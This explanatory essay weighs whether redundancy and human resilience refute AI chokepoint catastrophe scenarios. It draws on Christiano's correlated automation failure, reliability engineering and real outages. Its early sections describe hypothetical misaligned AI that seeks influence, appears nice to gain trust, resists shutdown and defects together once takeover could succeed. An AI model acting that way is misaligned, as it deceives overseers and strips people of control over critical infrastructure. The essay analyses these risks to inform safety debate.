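# Redundancy and human resilience as objections to AI chokepoint catastrophe

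## What is a chokepoint catastrophe, and why might redundancy prevent it?

A chokepoint catastrophe is a hypothetical disaster in which AI systems come to run a few services that everything else depends on, and people then permanently lose those services or control of them. It matters to the debate about AI risk because it doesn't require superintelligence, meaning a machine far cleverer than any human at nearly everything. Fairly capable software would suffice if enough of the world depended on it. The usual objection is that people could fall back on backup systems, other countries, competing AI products and their own ability to improvise.

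The electricity grid is the easiest example of a chokepoint function, a service whose loss would stop many other services. Grid operators have to match supply to demand every second. If they fail over a wide area, water pumps, phone masts, fuel pumps and card terminals stop, either immediately or when their backup batteries and diesel run out. This is a cascading failure, in which each service stops because something it depends on has stopped. The cascade can also make the grid harder to restore, because repair crews need fuel and telephones, and most large power stations need outside electricity to start.

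Suppose AI systems ran a power grid's control room. There could be a breakdown, where the grid stops working, for example because the software misjudges a storm and a region loses power. There could also be a capture, where the power stays on but people can no longer direct the system or take back control. The operators ask for a change and don't get it, and they can't remove the software without causing the blackout they installed it to prevent. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, discusses this kind of case. Most discussion of backups concerns breakdowns, and a backup such as a diesel generator would do little to help with a capture.

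Neither one is automatically a lasting catastrophe, which means extinction, a collapse from which civilisation does not recover, or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The question came up at a workshop during AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023). An audience member suggested that the world was already in this position, since a large fraction of humanity would die if the power grid went out. Christiano found that plausible but called it "maybe small potatoes" compared with the subject of his talk, the total disempowerment of humanity.

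### Christiano's correlated automation failure

The chokepoint argument goes back to Christiano's blog post *What failure looks like* (2019), although he said there that none of its concerns were new. Half of the post describes a slow drift in which machines pursue whatever people can measure and human intentions gradually stop mattering. The other half, which bears on chokepoints, describes a sudden breakdown.

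The scenario begins in training, when developers search through a huge number of candidate policies and keep the ones that score well, without knowing in any detail how those policies work. A policy that aims to increase its own influence would also score well, because doing the job well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano didn't know how often such policies would appear. He thought it very plausible that they would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers made a real effort to avoid them.

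In the early years the resulting systems are useful and look harmless. Now and then one fails badly. For example, an automated company disappears with the money, or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources when someone tries to shut it down. People fix these problems, and reliance on automation keeps growing. Many people have a general sense of the danger, but nobody can say how large it is, and reducing it would cost a lot, so governments may do little until they get a clear warning. They may not get one, because a society that is good at catching small failures may never see a medium-sized one.

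At some point the world can no longer recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems go wrong together. Before that point, a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend) loses by misbehaving, because someone will switch it off. After it, the system may gain more from holding influence over whatever is left than from going along with existing institutions.

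Then a shock occurs, perhaps a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems respond badly and make the disturbance larger. That pushes other systems into conditions unlike anything in their training, where they fail as well, and frightened people add to the failures. Christiano expected the catastrophe to happen in a period like this, because that would be when recovery first became impossible. He thought it would differ from an ordinary disaster because many influence-seeking systems would still be running afterward, and they would be too sophisticated for people to get rid of.

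There are two mechanisms here. Some systems fail because conditions are strange, while others stop cooperating because they benefit from it. A spare system with a different design might well survive the strange conditions, but it is much less clear that it would help against a system with a reason to wait until the spare is down too. Christiano also sketched a quieter ending, a capture with no visible disaster, in which armies and bureaucracies automate until, one day, a military leader gives an order and nothing happens.

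In the 2023 talk, Christiano put much more weight on the "correlated" part. He said a single AI system that behaves badly is generally not a problem, because plenty of other AI systems would oppose it or report it to humans. The problem arises if all the most capable systems share the same flaw. Each of them behaves as long as a takeover would fail, so they would all stop behaving at the same time, once a takeover could succeed. He compared this to a coup. In one stable state, every system stays in line because the others would crush it if it rebelled, and in another, nothing deters any of them because each expects the rest to join in. A war, or just enough visible disorder, could move the world from the first state to the second.

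He put the probability of such outcomes at "tens of percent" rather than calling them very likely, and guessed that if every deep-learning system in the world had turned on people that day, "we'd probably be OK". This guess was about the AI systems of February 2023 and how little depended on them then.

### What the critics answered

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Christiano's 2019 post in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. He read it as a story about agents in the economist's sense, people you pay to act for you. An agent who knows things you don't can keep a bit extra for itself, which economists call "agency rent". Hanson thought it plausible that if you do twice as much through agents, you lose about twice as much to them. But Christiano's argument requires the losses to outgrow the gains until people are catastrophically worse off than before. Hanson knew of no support for that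 in the large literature on agency problems, where the models typically assume perfectly rational agents and the losses are still limited. He also suggested that a child monarch is not obviously worse off for having cleverer ministers to choose from.

This is a fair demand for evidence. But Hanson's own list of what makes agents harder to manage includes actions hidden from both the principal and the other agents, and easy coordination among agents. Those are close to the conditions Christiano assumes. The standard models also tend to assume that somebody can enforce the contract, which is in doubt once enforcement is automated too.

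Readers of the 2019 post raised other doubts in the comments. One was that the most influential systems also have the most to lose from a collapse, so they could be expected to police one another. Readers also argued that every world leader could launch a coup tomorrow, and the world might never recover, yet nobody expects this because the leaders have no way to bind each other to the plan. Someone replied that many commanders broke away during the Chinese warlord era without any overall agreement. Another complaint was that the post is vague about what separates a shock people can recover from and one they can't, including whether the AI systems would have to control armies or whether controlling infrastructure would be enough. The post doesn't settle this, and much of the disagreement about redundancy depends on it.

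### The argument as a chain of premises

It is possible to state the argument without Christiano's influence-seeking systems, which then become just one of the ways to reach its third step:

1. Delegation: people hand the running of chokepoint functions to AI systems.
2. Concentration: a few systems, or many systems that share a design or a supplier, do most of this work.
3. Failure or misuse: at some point those systems stop doing the work properly, or an attacker or a misaligned system turns them to another purpose.
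4. Spread: the trouble gets past the backups and beyond the place where it began, and takes dependent functions with it.
5. No recovery: people cannot restore the function, replace it or regain control of it before the loss turns into a lasting catastrophe.

The conclusion requires all five steps. If each step had a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 3 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it would be about a third. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the calculation only shows how much the result depends on how likely each step makes the next. A critic who can show that any one step fails doesn't need to dispute the others.

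Concentration is the premise best supported by everyday evidence. An opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, *Microsoft to FAA outage highlights the perils of creating a world more complex than we need* (2026), gives the example of UPI, the Indian system that puts a huge share of the country's everyday payments through one operator. When UPI fails, vegetable sellers and large retailers lose it at the same time. It failed four times in under three weeks in spring 2025, recovering each time, and had another nationwide outage in February 2026.

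### Which premise each part of the objection attacks

Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function, so that the function continues if one of them fails. Someone who appeals to redundancy denies premise 4. For example, if the AI controller at one substation fails, a simpler controller takes over and the failure goes no further. This defence works only to the extent that the two controllers are separate, so the argument again depends on whether premise 2 is true.

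Someone who appeals to geographic spread also denies premise 4, but on a larger scale. A blackout in Europe does not cut power in Australia, because no cable joins the two grids. Geographic spread also weakens premise 5, since an undamaged region can send transformers, food and engineers to a damaged one. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, began their study of AI and extinction with a similar hypothesis, that humans are too adaptable and dispersed for anything to wipe them out. Software complicates this a little, because two grids with no cable between them can still run the same program.

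The existence of rival AI systems is an objection to premises 2 and 3. If several suppliers compete, no single failure disables everything, and other systems can detect and fight one that someone has turned to harmful ends. Christiano accepts this for a single bad system, but he disputes whether the rivals would differ from one another in the ways that matter.

Human workarounds are an objection to premise 5. People can use substitution, which means replacing a lost input or service with another or using less of it, as when shops take cash because the card network is down. They can also use manual fallback, which means doing the job by hand or with simpler tools until the automation returns. Workarounds are the only one of the four defences that could still work after the other three had failed.

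None of the four challenges premise 1, but the critics who have made the fullest case for resilience also challenge that premise, with a separate argument.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on resilience

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made their case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which brought large changes. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

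Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI takes decades to spread through safety-critical work, and that organisations delegate consequential decisions to a system only after it has proved reliable in less critical ones. A system that took its instructions far too literally would fail those early trials. But as Christiano had already pointed out, if people give influence to systems that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best strategy for a system that wants influence. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that kind of deception as an engineering problem, which AI will worsen but also help people detect. The two sides disagree here about what future AI systems will be like, and adding backup systems would not resolve that disagreement.

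Their main answer to catastrophic risk, though, is resilience. They use the governance scholars Marchant and Stevens's definition, "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A resilient society keeps performing its core functions after a shock, even if other things change. It prepares in advance so that a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, is less likely to cause harm, and so that any harm is smaller.

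Narayanan and Kapoor sort the policies into four groups. The first supports the general health of society, including a free press and fair labour markets. The second lays the groundwork for good defences through research money, transparency rules and technical expertise in government. The third contains measures that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth promotes competition, open models and a variety of regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously recommend this last group because it helps if AI is a normal technology, but they admit that, unlike the others, it could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

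For individual AI systems, they point to safety engineering practices such as building redundancy into critical components, adding fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and fitting circuit breakers that halt operations when some measure crosses a threshold. The American stock market got new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Outside the AI system, they want stronger protection for critical infrastructure and better cybersecurity. These defences are useful whatever the source of the threat, since a well-protected grid is harder for both a criminal gang and a misaligned AI system to bring down.

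They use the worry about concentration to argue against policies that would keep powerful AI in a few hands. If many applications rely on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw in it can exploit them all, much as worms spread through Windows computers worldwide in the 2000s. Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), argues that restricting who can get the technology is brittle because it relies on "a single chokepoint", while resilience spreads the defences across society.

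The same two essays contain large concessions. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a company deploying AI could be so big and powerful that its carelessness "might take down civilization with it". Their example was an AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device and could destroy data on a catastrophic scale if it misbehaved. They answered that such concentration of power is a bigger problem than the accident, and a reason to decentralise. They also left military AI out of their analysis. In 2026 they wrote that schools, hospitals and power grids are under-defended and will be at real risk, that better defences need investment and planning, and that the American government's record on this has been underwhelming. So the resilience they describe is mostly something they want governments to build, and the essays are not good evidence that it already exists.

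### A weak claim and a strong one

"Backups would keep it temporary" can mean that no single failure of a chokepoint function is permanent or, more strongly, that no combination of failures is. People often offer evidence for the weaker claim, such as a list of blackouts that ended, as if it supported the stronger one.

Christiano accepts the weak claim, and his scenario depends on it, because reliance on AI keeps growing only if the small failures can be fixed. To refute his premise 5, a critic needs the strong claim, or at least a softer version in which permanent combinations of failures are possible but too unlikely to worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor do not hold the strong claim unconditionally, as their concession about an overly powerful company shows.

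Ordinary outages can involve several faults at once. Microsoft's email and Teams services went down worldwide on 12 November 2026. According to the Hindustan Times, Microsoft initially attributed the outage to a simultaneous combination of a software bug, extra traffic after a network change and a shortage of working servers. Any one of these alone would probably have been manageable. The outage was nothing close to a catastrophe, but it shows how a defence can be adequate against each fault on its own and still fail against several together.

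Defenders of the chokepoint argument have three replies to the objection: failures can be linked, targeting can be deliberate, and past crises are a limited guide. All three need to be tested against the evidence.

The linked-failure reply is that backups may not be independent. Two control systems from different vendors might run on the same cloud service or contain the same flawed library, so that one event disables both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Unlike a cascade, it can happen even when neither system depends on the other. If such failures are common among AI systems, counting backups overstates the protection they give.

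Deliberate targeting lets an attacker choose which failures happen together. Unlike a storm, a human attacker or a capable misaligned system might look for the spare transformer, disable it first, and then wait to strike until conditions are already bad. We should therefore expect combinations of failures that would almost never arise by chance, so the frequency of past accidents is a poor guide to the risk.

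The last reply is that past recoveries may be weak evidence about future ones, because they happened while people ran most of these functions and knew how they worked. That may be changing already. The Hindustan Times piece describes years of layoffs, outsourcing and early retirement among the engineers who know why systems are built the way they are. It also reports that in May the US Federal Aviation Administration, which has long been short of air traffic controllers, lowered the number it counts as full staffing from 14,633 to 12,563, citing efficiency and automation. The record is also subject to a selection effect, since a civilisation that never recovered would have left nobody to record its failure. The record therefore can't rule out a permanent failure, but it can't show how likely one is either.

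## How much does a backup help when failures are linked?

The case for backups usually starts with multiplying probabilities. Suppose a control system fails one in every 100 times it is needed, and an operator installs three of them, any one of which can do the job alone. If the failures are unrelated, the probability that all three fail at once is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A fourth system would make it one in 100 million. If the AI systems running a power grid behaved like this, they would almost never all fail together, and the chokepoint argument would not hold.

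The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that learning that one system has failed doesn't change the odds for the others. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten techniques for keeping an AI system safe, each of which fails with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection. Dung and Mai then compared seven real techniques and tentatively concluded that many of their weaknesses are shared, though with a fair amount of variation.

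### The beta-factor model

Most real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Nuclear engineers have worked on linked failures longest, and Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* dates the first guideline to a 1975 reactor safety study. The simplest model engineers use, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a shared cause and that the rest are independent. It also assumes that every component in the group fails when the shared cause occurs, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software.

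Take the three control systems again and let a tenth of failures be shared, so β = 0.1:

- shared failures: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
- each system's own failures: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009
- all three fail: 0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001 + 0.0000007 ≈ 0.001

Joint failure has risen from one in a million to about one in 1,000. Adding systems hardly changes this:

| Systems installed | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
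|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The first backup is worth having because it makes a total failure about nine times rarer. After that, adding more systems can't reduce the risk below the limit set by the shared cause. An operator with three systems who halved β to 0.05 would cut the chance of total failure to about one in 2,000, so money is better spent on making the existing systems more separate than on adding another.

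Analysts identify components that might fail from the same cause by looking for what they have in common. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) groups components that are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For AI controllers, the relevant similarities would presumably include the underlying model, the cloud provider and the software update schedule.

The model is crude because a real shared cause often disables only two systems out of three, which more elaborate models allow for. β is also hard to estimate, because joint failures of good equipment are rare. Nuclear analysts can draw on decades of records from pumps, valves and generators. No comparable record exists for AI systems in control rooms, so the figure of a tenth is only an illustration.

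### Why separately written programs fail together

One way to reduce the shared fraction is to have separate teams write programs for the same job, run them all, and let the majority decide the output. Engineers call this N-version programming, where N is the number of programs. According to the software-engineering blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026), the idea dates from 1978 and was mostly confined to safety-critical work because N programs cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made code cheap, and people are experimenting with the method again.

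Even if the teams never communicate, their programs generally won't fail independently, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a report for NASA.

They explained it with two coins. Both coins land tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails on 25 per cent of tosses. The true figure is 26 per cent, the average of 0.4² and 0.6². Neither coin affects the other, but seeing one land tails is evidence that the conditions favour tails, which makes tails more likely for the other coin too.

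For software, let θ(x) be the chance that a program fails on input x, if we pick the program at random from all those that teams might have written. Two separately written programs then both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². To get the overall rate, take the average, written E, over all the inputs that turn up in use:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Assuming independence would give E[θ]² alone. Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the difficulty differs from input to input. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

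Suppose θ is 0.001 on 99 per cent of inputs and 0.5 on the other 1 per cent:

- one program fails: 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599
- both fail, if independent: 0.00599² ≈ 0.000036
- both fail, in fact: 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025

The two programs fail together about 70 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and nearly all of these joint failures come from the hard 1 per cent of inputs. The main program fails on only 0.6 per cent of inputs, but when it does, the spare also fails 42 per cent of the time.

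This also assumes that hard inputs arrive at their natural rate. An attacker who can choose the input doesn't have to break either program. They will choose a hard input every time, and both programs will then fail with probability 0.25, a hundred times the probability when inputs arrive naturally.

Eckhardt and Lee used a milder example to ask how many programs a designer would need. In their example, about 99 per cent of inputs cause no failures, and even on the worst inputs only a tenth of programs fail. A single program fails on two inputs in 10,000. A designer who assumed independent failures would order five programs to get below one failure in a billion by majority vote, but under their model it takes seventeen. They also found that adding programs to the vote makes a wrong result more likely on any input that more than half of all possible programs would get wrong. They made up these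 distributions because nobody had measured any, and they said that real data were needed.

Their model assumes that both programs come from the same pool, so the same inputs are hard for both. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a later version in which the teams must use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own hard inputs. If the second program in the worked example has a different hard 1 per cent, both programs fail together on about 0.000011 of inputs, less than a third of the rate if they failed independently. The attacker's best input succeeds with probability 0.0005 instead of 0.25.

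So a backup with different weaknesses can do even better than multiplying the two failure rates would predict, but it is hard to know that you have one. Littlewood and colleagues point out that to estimate θ for even one input, you would need to try it on a large number of independently written programs. In practice, they say, you can't assume that two programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands will fail together only once in a million, so you have to test them as a pair.

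### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, a task that came from an aerospace company. The students were told not to discuss it with one another.

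Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson gave every program a different set, so that one set of tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. They ran the programs on a million random cases and compared each program's 241 results per case with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the million cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, that would have happened on about 126. The difference is about a hundred standard deviations, which is too large to be due to chance. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

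The common faults examined turned up at both universities, so taking the same classes doesn't explain them either. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in pure mathematics but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as others.

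The inventors of the method objected to the result. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had chosen too small a problem and tested a casual classroom process, with too little testing and no proper development rules. In their own later experiment, six programs had 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson answered their critics in 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that the critics had counted identical faults but had never tested whether failures were independent. Programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, as several of theirs had. They also noted that their students' programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics had since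 collected the same kind of data from 20 new programs and reached the same conclusion in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument about independence. The complaint about scale has more merit. The longest program was about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other applications. It's hard to generalize from those programs to a modern AI system, which nobody writes line by line, although language models from rival companies do tend to make some of the same mistakes.

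Diverse backups helped a good deal in the experiment, although people often cite it as proof that they don't work. A single program failed with an average probability of 0.0007, while a group of three, deciding by majority, failed with probability 0.00004, about 18 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed far less often still, with a probability of roughly one in a million. In the NASA experiment, the average fell from 0.006 for one program to 0.0002 for three. Littlewood and colleagues add that these are averages, and that some groups of three did considerably worse than some single programs. A buyer gets one particular group and can't easily tell whether it is one of the worse ones.

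### When one failure causes the next

In the cases so far, the systems fail together without affecting each other. In a cascade, one failure causes the next, and a backup that protects against one kind of failure may be useless against the other. Two identical controllers with their own batteries will keep running through a power cut but crash on the same software bug. Two controllers of quite different design won't share the bug, but both will fail if they need the same telephone network and it goes down.

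*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2010) was motivated by the Italian blackout of September 2003, in which power stations and the communication network that helped control them caused each other to fail. The paper models two networks in which each node depends on a partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network.

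The cascade starts when some power nodes fail at random. Their partners in the communication network then fail too, which cuts other communication nodes off from the main body of that network. Those nodes also fail, and so do their partners in the power network. Failures keep passing between the two networks until the damage stops spreading or no large connected part is left.

In a simple random network where each node has four links on average, the main body shrinks gradually as nodes are removed at random, and disappears only when nearly 75 per cent are gone. With two such networks that depend on each other, the limit falls to about 39 per cent, and the collapse is sudden, because a large part of both networks still works until just before that point and almost nothing works after it. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, the few nodes with very many links, make a single network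 better at surviving random failures but make a linked pair worse at it. Removing the hubs deliberately would do even more damage.

This result gives some mathematical support to the idea of a point past which a society can't easily recover. But the model leaves out most of what limits real cascades. In the basic version, every node depends completely on its partner, and there are no batteries or repairs. Korkali and colleagues, in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), used a more realistic model of electricity flows and let the communication network help operators respond. In all but the most extreme cases, linking the two networks more closely made the grid safer. So whether AI control makes cascades worse depends a lot on what happens when the AI loses its connection. If a substation keeps running on its last settings, the cascade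 may stop there.

### Do backups create problems of their own?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices can themselves cause accidents. Every backup adds parts, wiring and switching logic, which can interact in ways that designers didn't plan for and operators don't understand in time. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that designers had added late as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, causing some of the fuel to melt.

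Backups can also hide faults. If a spare takes over smoothly, the staff may not notice that the main system is broken. The spare can also break unnoticed, because a standby generator with a dead starter battery looks just like a working one until someone tries to start it. If a generator is tested once a year and breaks at a random time between tests, it will have been broken for six months on average by the next test, while the site's records still list it as a backup.

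John Downer, who studies how regulators judge technology, takes the argument further in a paper on aviation, *When failure is an option* (2009). He argues that redundancy has become the framework through which regulators see complex machines, and that ambiguities in it lead them to mispredict what redundancy does in practice. An inspector can count the hydraulic systems on an aircraft but has to judge whether they are independent, and in the calculation that judgement looks as certain as the count. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system.

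Scott Sagan, a political scientist who writes about nuclear security, similarly warns that an added component can introduce a fault that makes all the others fail, and that components that are independent on paper may not be in reality (quoted on the website Farnam Street). *Redundancy vs Resilience* (McGrath, 2018) reports that duplicate equipment in railway signalling has sometimes helped, but at other times has raised costs and reduced the safety margin of the whole railway.

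These arguments show that a backup can do harm, but not that it usually does. Perrow doesn't estimate how often added safety devices cause more accidents than they prevent, and the experiments with multiple programs suggest that backups do more good than harm on average. But the critics have a strong case against anyone who multiplies small probabilities together and treats the result as the real chance of failure.

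### The case for diverse, separated backups

Because failures can be linked, engineers don't rely on identical copies. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky explain in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* that such copies protect against worn-out hardware but share every design fault, so nuclear plants commonly use parallel channels of different designs. Each channel has its own inputs and can shut the reactor down without the other. British regulators also require the system that protects a reactor to be completely separate from the one that runs it, according to *2020 Vision*, an article on safety design by the consultancy Risktec.

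The Sizewell B reactor in England, for example, has two protection systems. The primary one runs on software, and the secondary one uses magnetic logic elements and no software, so a programming error can't disable both. The target for the primary system was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. To have 99 per cent confidence in that figure, you need about 46,000 test demands in a row without a failure, and the engineers ran a test of that size. Littlewood and colleagues report that the regulator eventually accepted one failure in 1,000 demands, after a study found that the risk would still be tolerable.

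Aircraft makers disagree about how different redundant systems should be. Airbus used different software versions in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping software teams apart would have restricted their conversations with the system engineers, which catch mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor. Boeing's objection is serious, since separate teams following the same wrong specification will all build the wrong thing.

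When Littlewood and colleagues reviewed the field in 2001, they knew of no catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in a safety-critical system with this kind of diversity. They called that weak evidence, because a single version might have been reliable enough on its own. They had firmer numbers from elsewhere. In one experiment with professional programmers, a second version masked about 70 per cent of the failures the first would have had alone. Even identical software sometimes helped. Tandem, which made fault-tolerant computers, ran two copies of the same program slightly out of step, and this caught 82 per cent of software failures, because many bugs appear only when a machine is in an unusual state.

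None of this achieves the reliability that civil aviation requires, about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at that level. Yet airliners are extremely reliable. Downer argues in *The Aviation Paradox* (2016) that manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from an enormous number of flights, so they know the reliability from experience. Nuclear reactors are too few and too varied for that. AI systems could build up hours of service quickly, but only if their developers stopped replacing them every few months.

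Many of the engineering successes also involve systems that can stop safely, unlike a power grid or a payment network. On the Airbus A310, if the two programs that control the wing flaps disagree for long enough, the system disconnects and the crew can still land safely. On the railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turns the signals red. A reactor's protection channels shut it down. The backup in these systems only has to detect a problem. Stopping a grid causes a blackout, so its backup has to keep doing the whole job, on the same difficult inputs that made the main system fail. Eckhardt and Lee's analysis covers this harder case, because it assumes that the software has no safe state to fall back on.

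## How did past infrastructure breakdowns end?

When a power grid's backups fail, the blackout lasts until engineers can restart the grid. Earlier breakdowns can therefore help us judge whether a future one would be temporary. Seven recent cases are well documented: power failures in Spain and Portugal, Texas and Puerto Rico; computer failures involving CrowdStrike, Amazon Web Services and a South Korean government data centre; and a flood at a factory that made most of America's intravenous fluid. Each began with an accident or bad weather rather than an attack. All seven ended, though the last homes in Puerto Rico had no power for almost eleven months.

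### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of engineers and regulators to investigate. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (ENTSO-E, 2025) presents the panel's first findings and describes the blackout as the most severe in Europe for over 20 years and the first that began with excess voltage.

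A generator disconnects itself to protect its equipment if the voltage around it gets too high. But many generators also hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating current without doing useful work. When one disconnects, the voltage rises for the rest. Three groups of generators, mostly in south-west Spain, dropped out within about 20 seconds. Together they had been supplying about 2,000 megawatts (MW), roughly 8 per cent of Spain's demand. More generators followed, and a few seconds later the peninsula's grid had separated from the rest of Europe and was collapsing.

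Spain had several defences that failed to prevent the blackout of 28 April 2025. Planners had checked that the grid could survive the loss of any single component, the usual standard, and found no problem, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). Around noon, operators noticed power swinging back and forth across the grid and calmed it with a procedure they shared with France, but this also raised the voltage. They had shunt reactors to lower it, but staff had to switch these by hand. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) puts the share already in use at about 58 per cent, and there was no time to connect the rest. Finally, an automatic system began cutting off customers, which helps when a grid is short of electricity but couldn't stop a collapse caused by excess voltage.

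Most of the defences worked as intended, but they were designed for a different failure. The panel found no single root cause.

### How engineers restart a dead grid

Most large power stations can't start without outside electricity. To restart a grid after a total blackout, engineers can draw power from a neighbouring grid, which is easier, or do a black start, which relies on a few power stations that can start on their own. These are usually hydroelectric or gas plants with a battery or a diesel generator.

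A black start goes roughly like this:

1. The plant starts on its own supply and energises a short stretch of line.
2. Operators connect a small group of customers, because the generator needs something to supply. If they connect too many at once, the generator slows down and trips. If they connect too few, the voltage on the nearly empty line can rise too high.
3. This small powered area, which engineers call an island, sends electricity to a bigger power station so that it can start as well.
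4. Operators build several islands, match their voltage, frequency and timing, and then join them together.

A mistake at any stage can shut an island down, and the operators have to start it again.

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), used electricity from France to get its first substation running at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse. Morocco also supplied power, and by 15:30 Spain had eight black-start islands as well. Portugal had to start without outside power, so its operator, REN (2025), used a gas plant near Porto and a hydroelectric dam at Castelo de Bode. The news agency Lusa (2025) reported that some starts failed and that operators had to rebuild islands. Electricity from Spain didn't arrive until 18:36, about six hours into the blackout.

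After the Iberian blackout, Portugal restored its transmission network by 00:22 and Spain by 04:00. By 07:00, Red Eléctrica was meeting 99.95 per cent of demand. Nearly 60 million people live in the two countries, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports at least seven deaths, including three from carbon monoxide produced by emergency generators.

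Digital Substation (2026) reports that Portugal's energy regulator has since ordered two more black-start plants and that the panel urged operators to test such plants every three years. According to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, the experts also want automation to replace manual switching because people were too slow. Switching a shunt reactor automatically doesn't require AI. But premise 1 of the chokepoint argument, delegation, could come true in this way without anyone being careless, if giving people less of the work is the sensible response to a blackout.

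### The AWS outage

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in one group of American data centres disrupted thousands of websites and apps around the world, including Signal and Snapchat, as The Pragmatic Engineer reported. The data centres belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The part that failed had two backups, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

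A program maintained the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Three copies of the program ran in separate zones, so that losing one wouldn't matter. On the night of the outage, one copy was running very slowly. It had checked at the start that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB the check was out of date, and it wrote an old list over a newer one. A second copy was clearing out old lists at that moment, and it deleted the list that had just gone into use. This left DynamoDB with no addresses and the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any of the three copies from repairing it.

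Three copies of the same program wrote to the same records, though any one of them could have done the job alone. The fault came from two copies interfering with each other, which couldn't have happened with a single copy. It's a good modern example of Perrow's complaint that safety devices can cause accidents.

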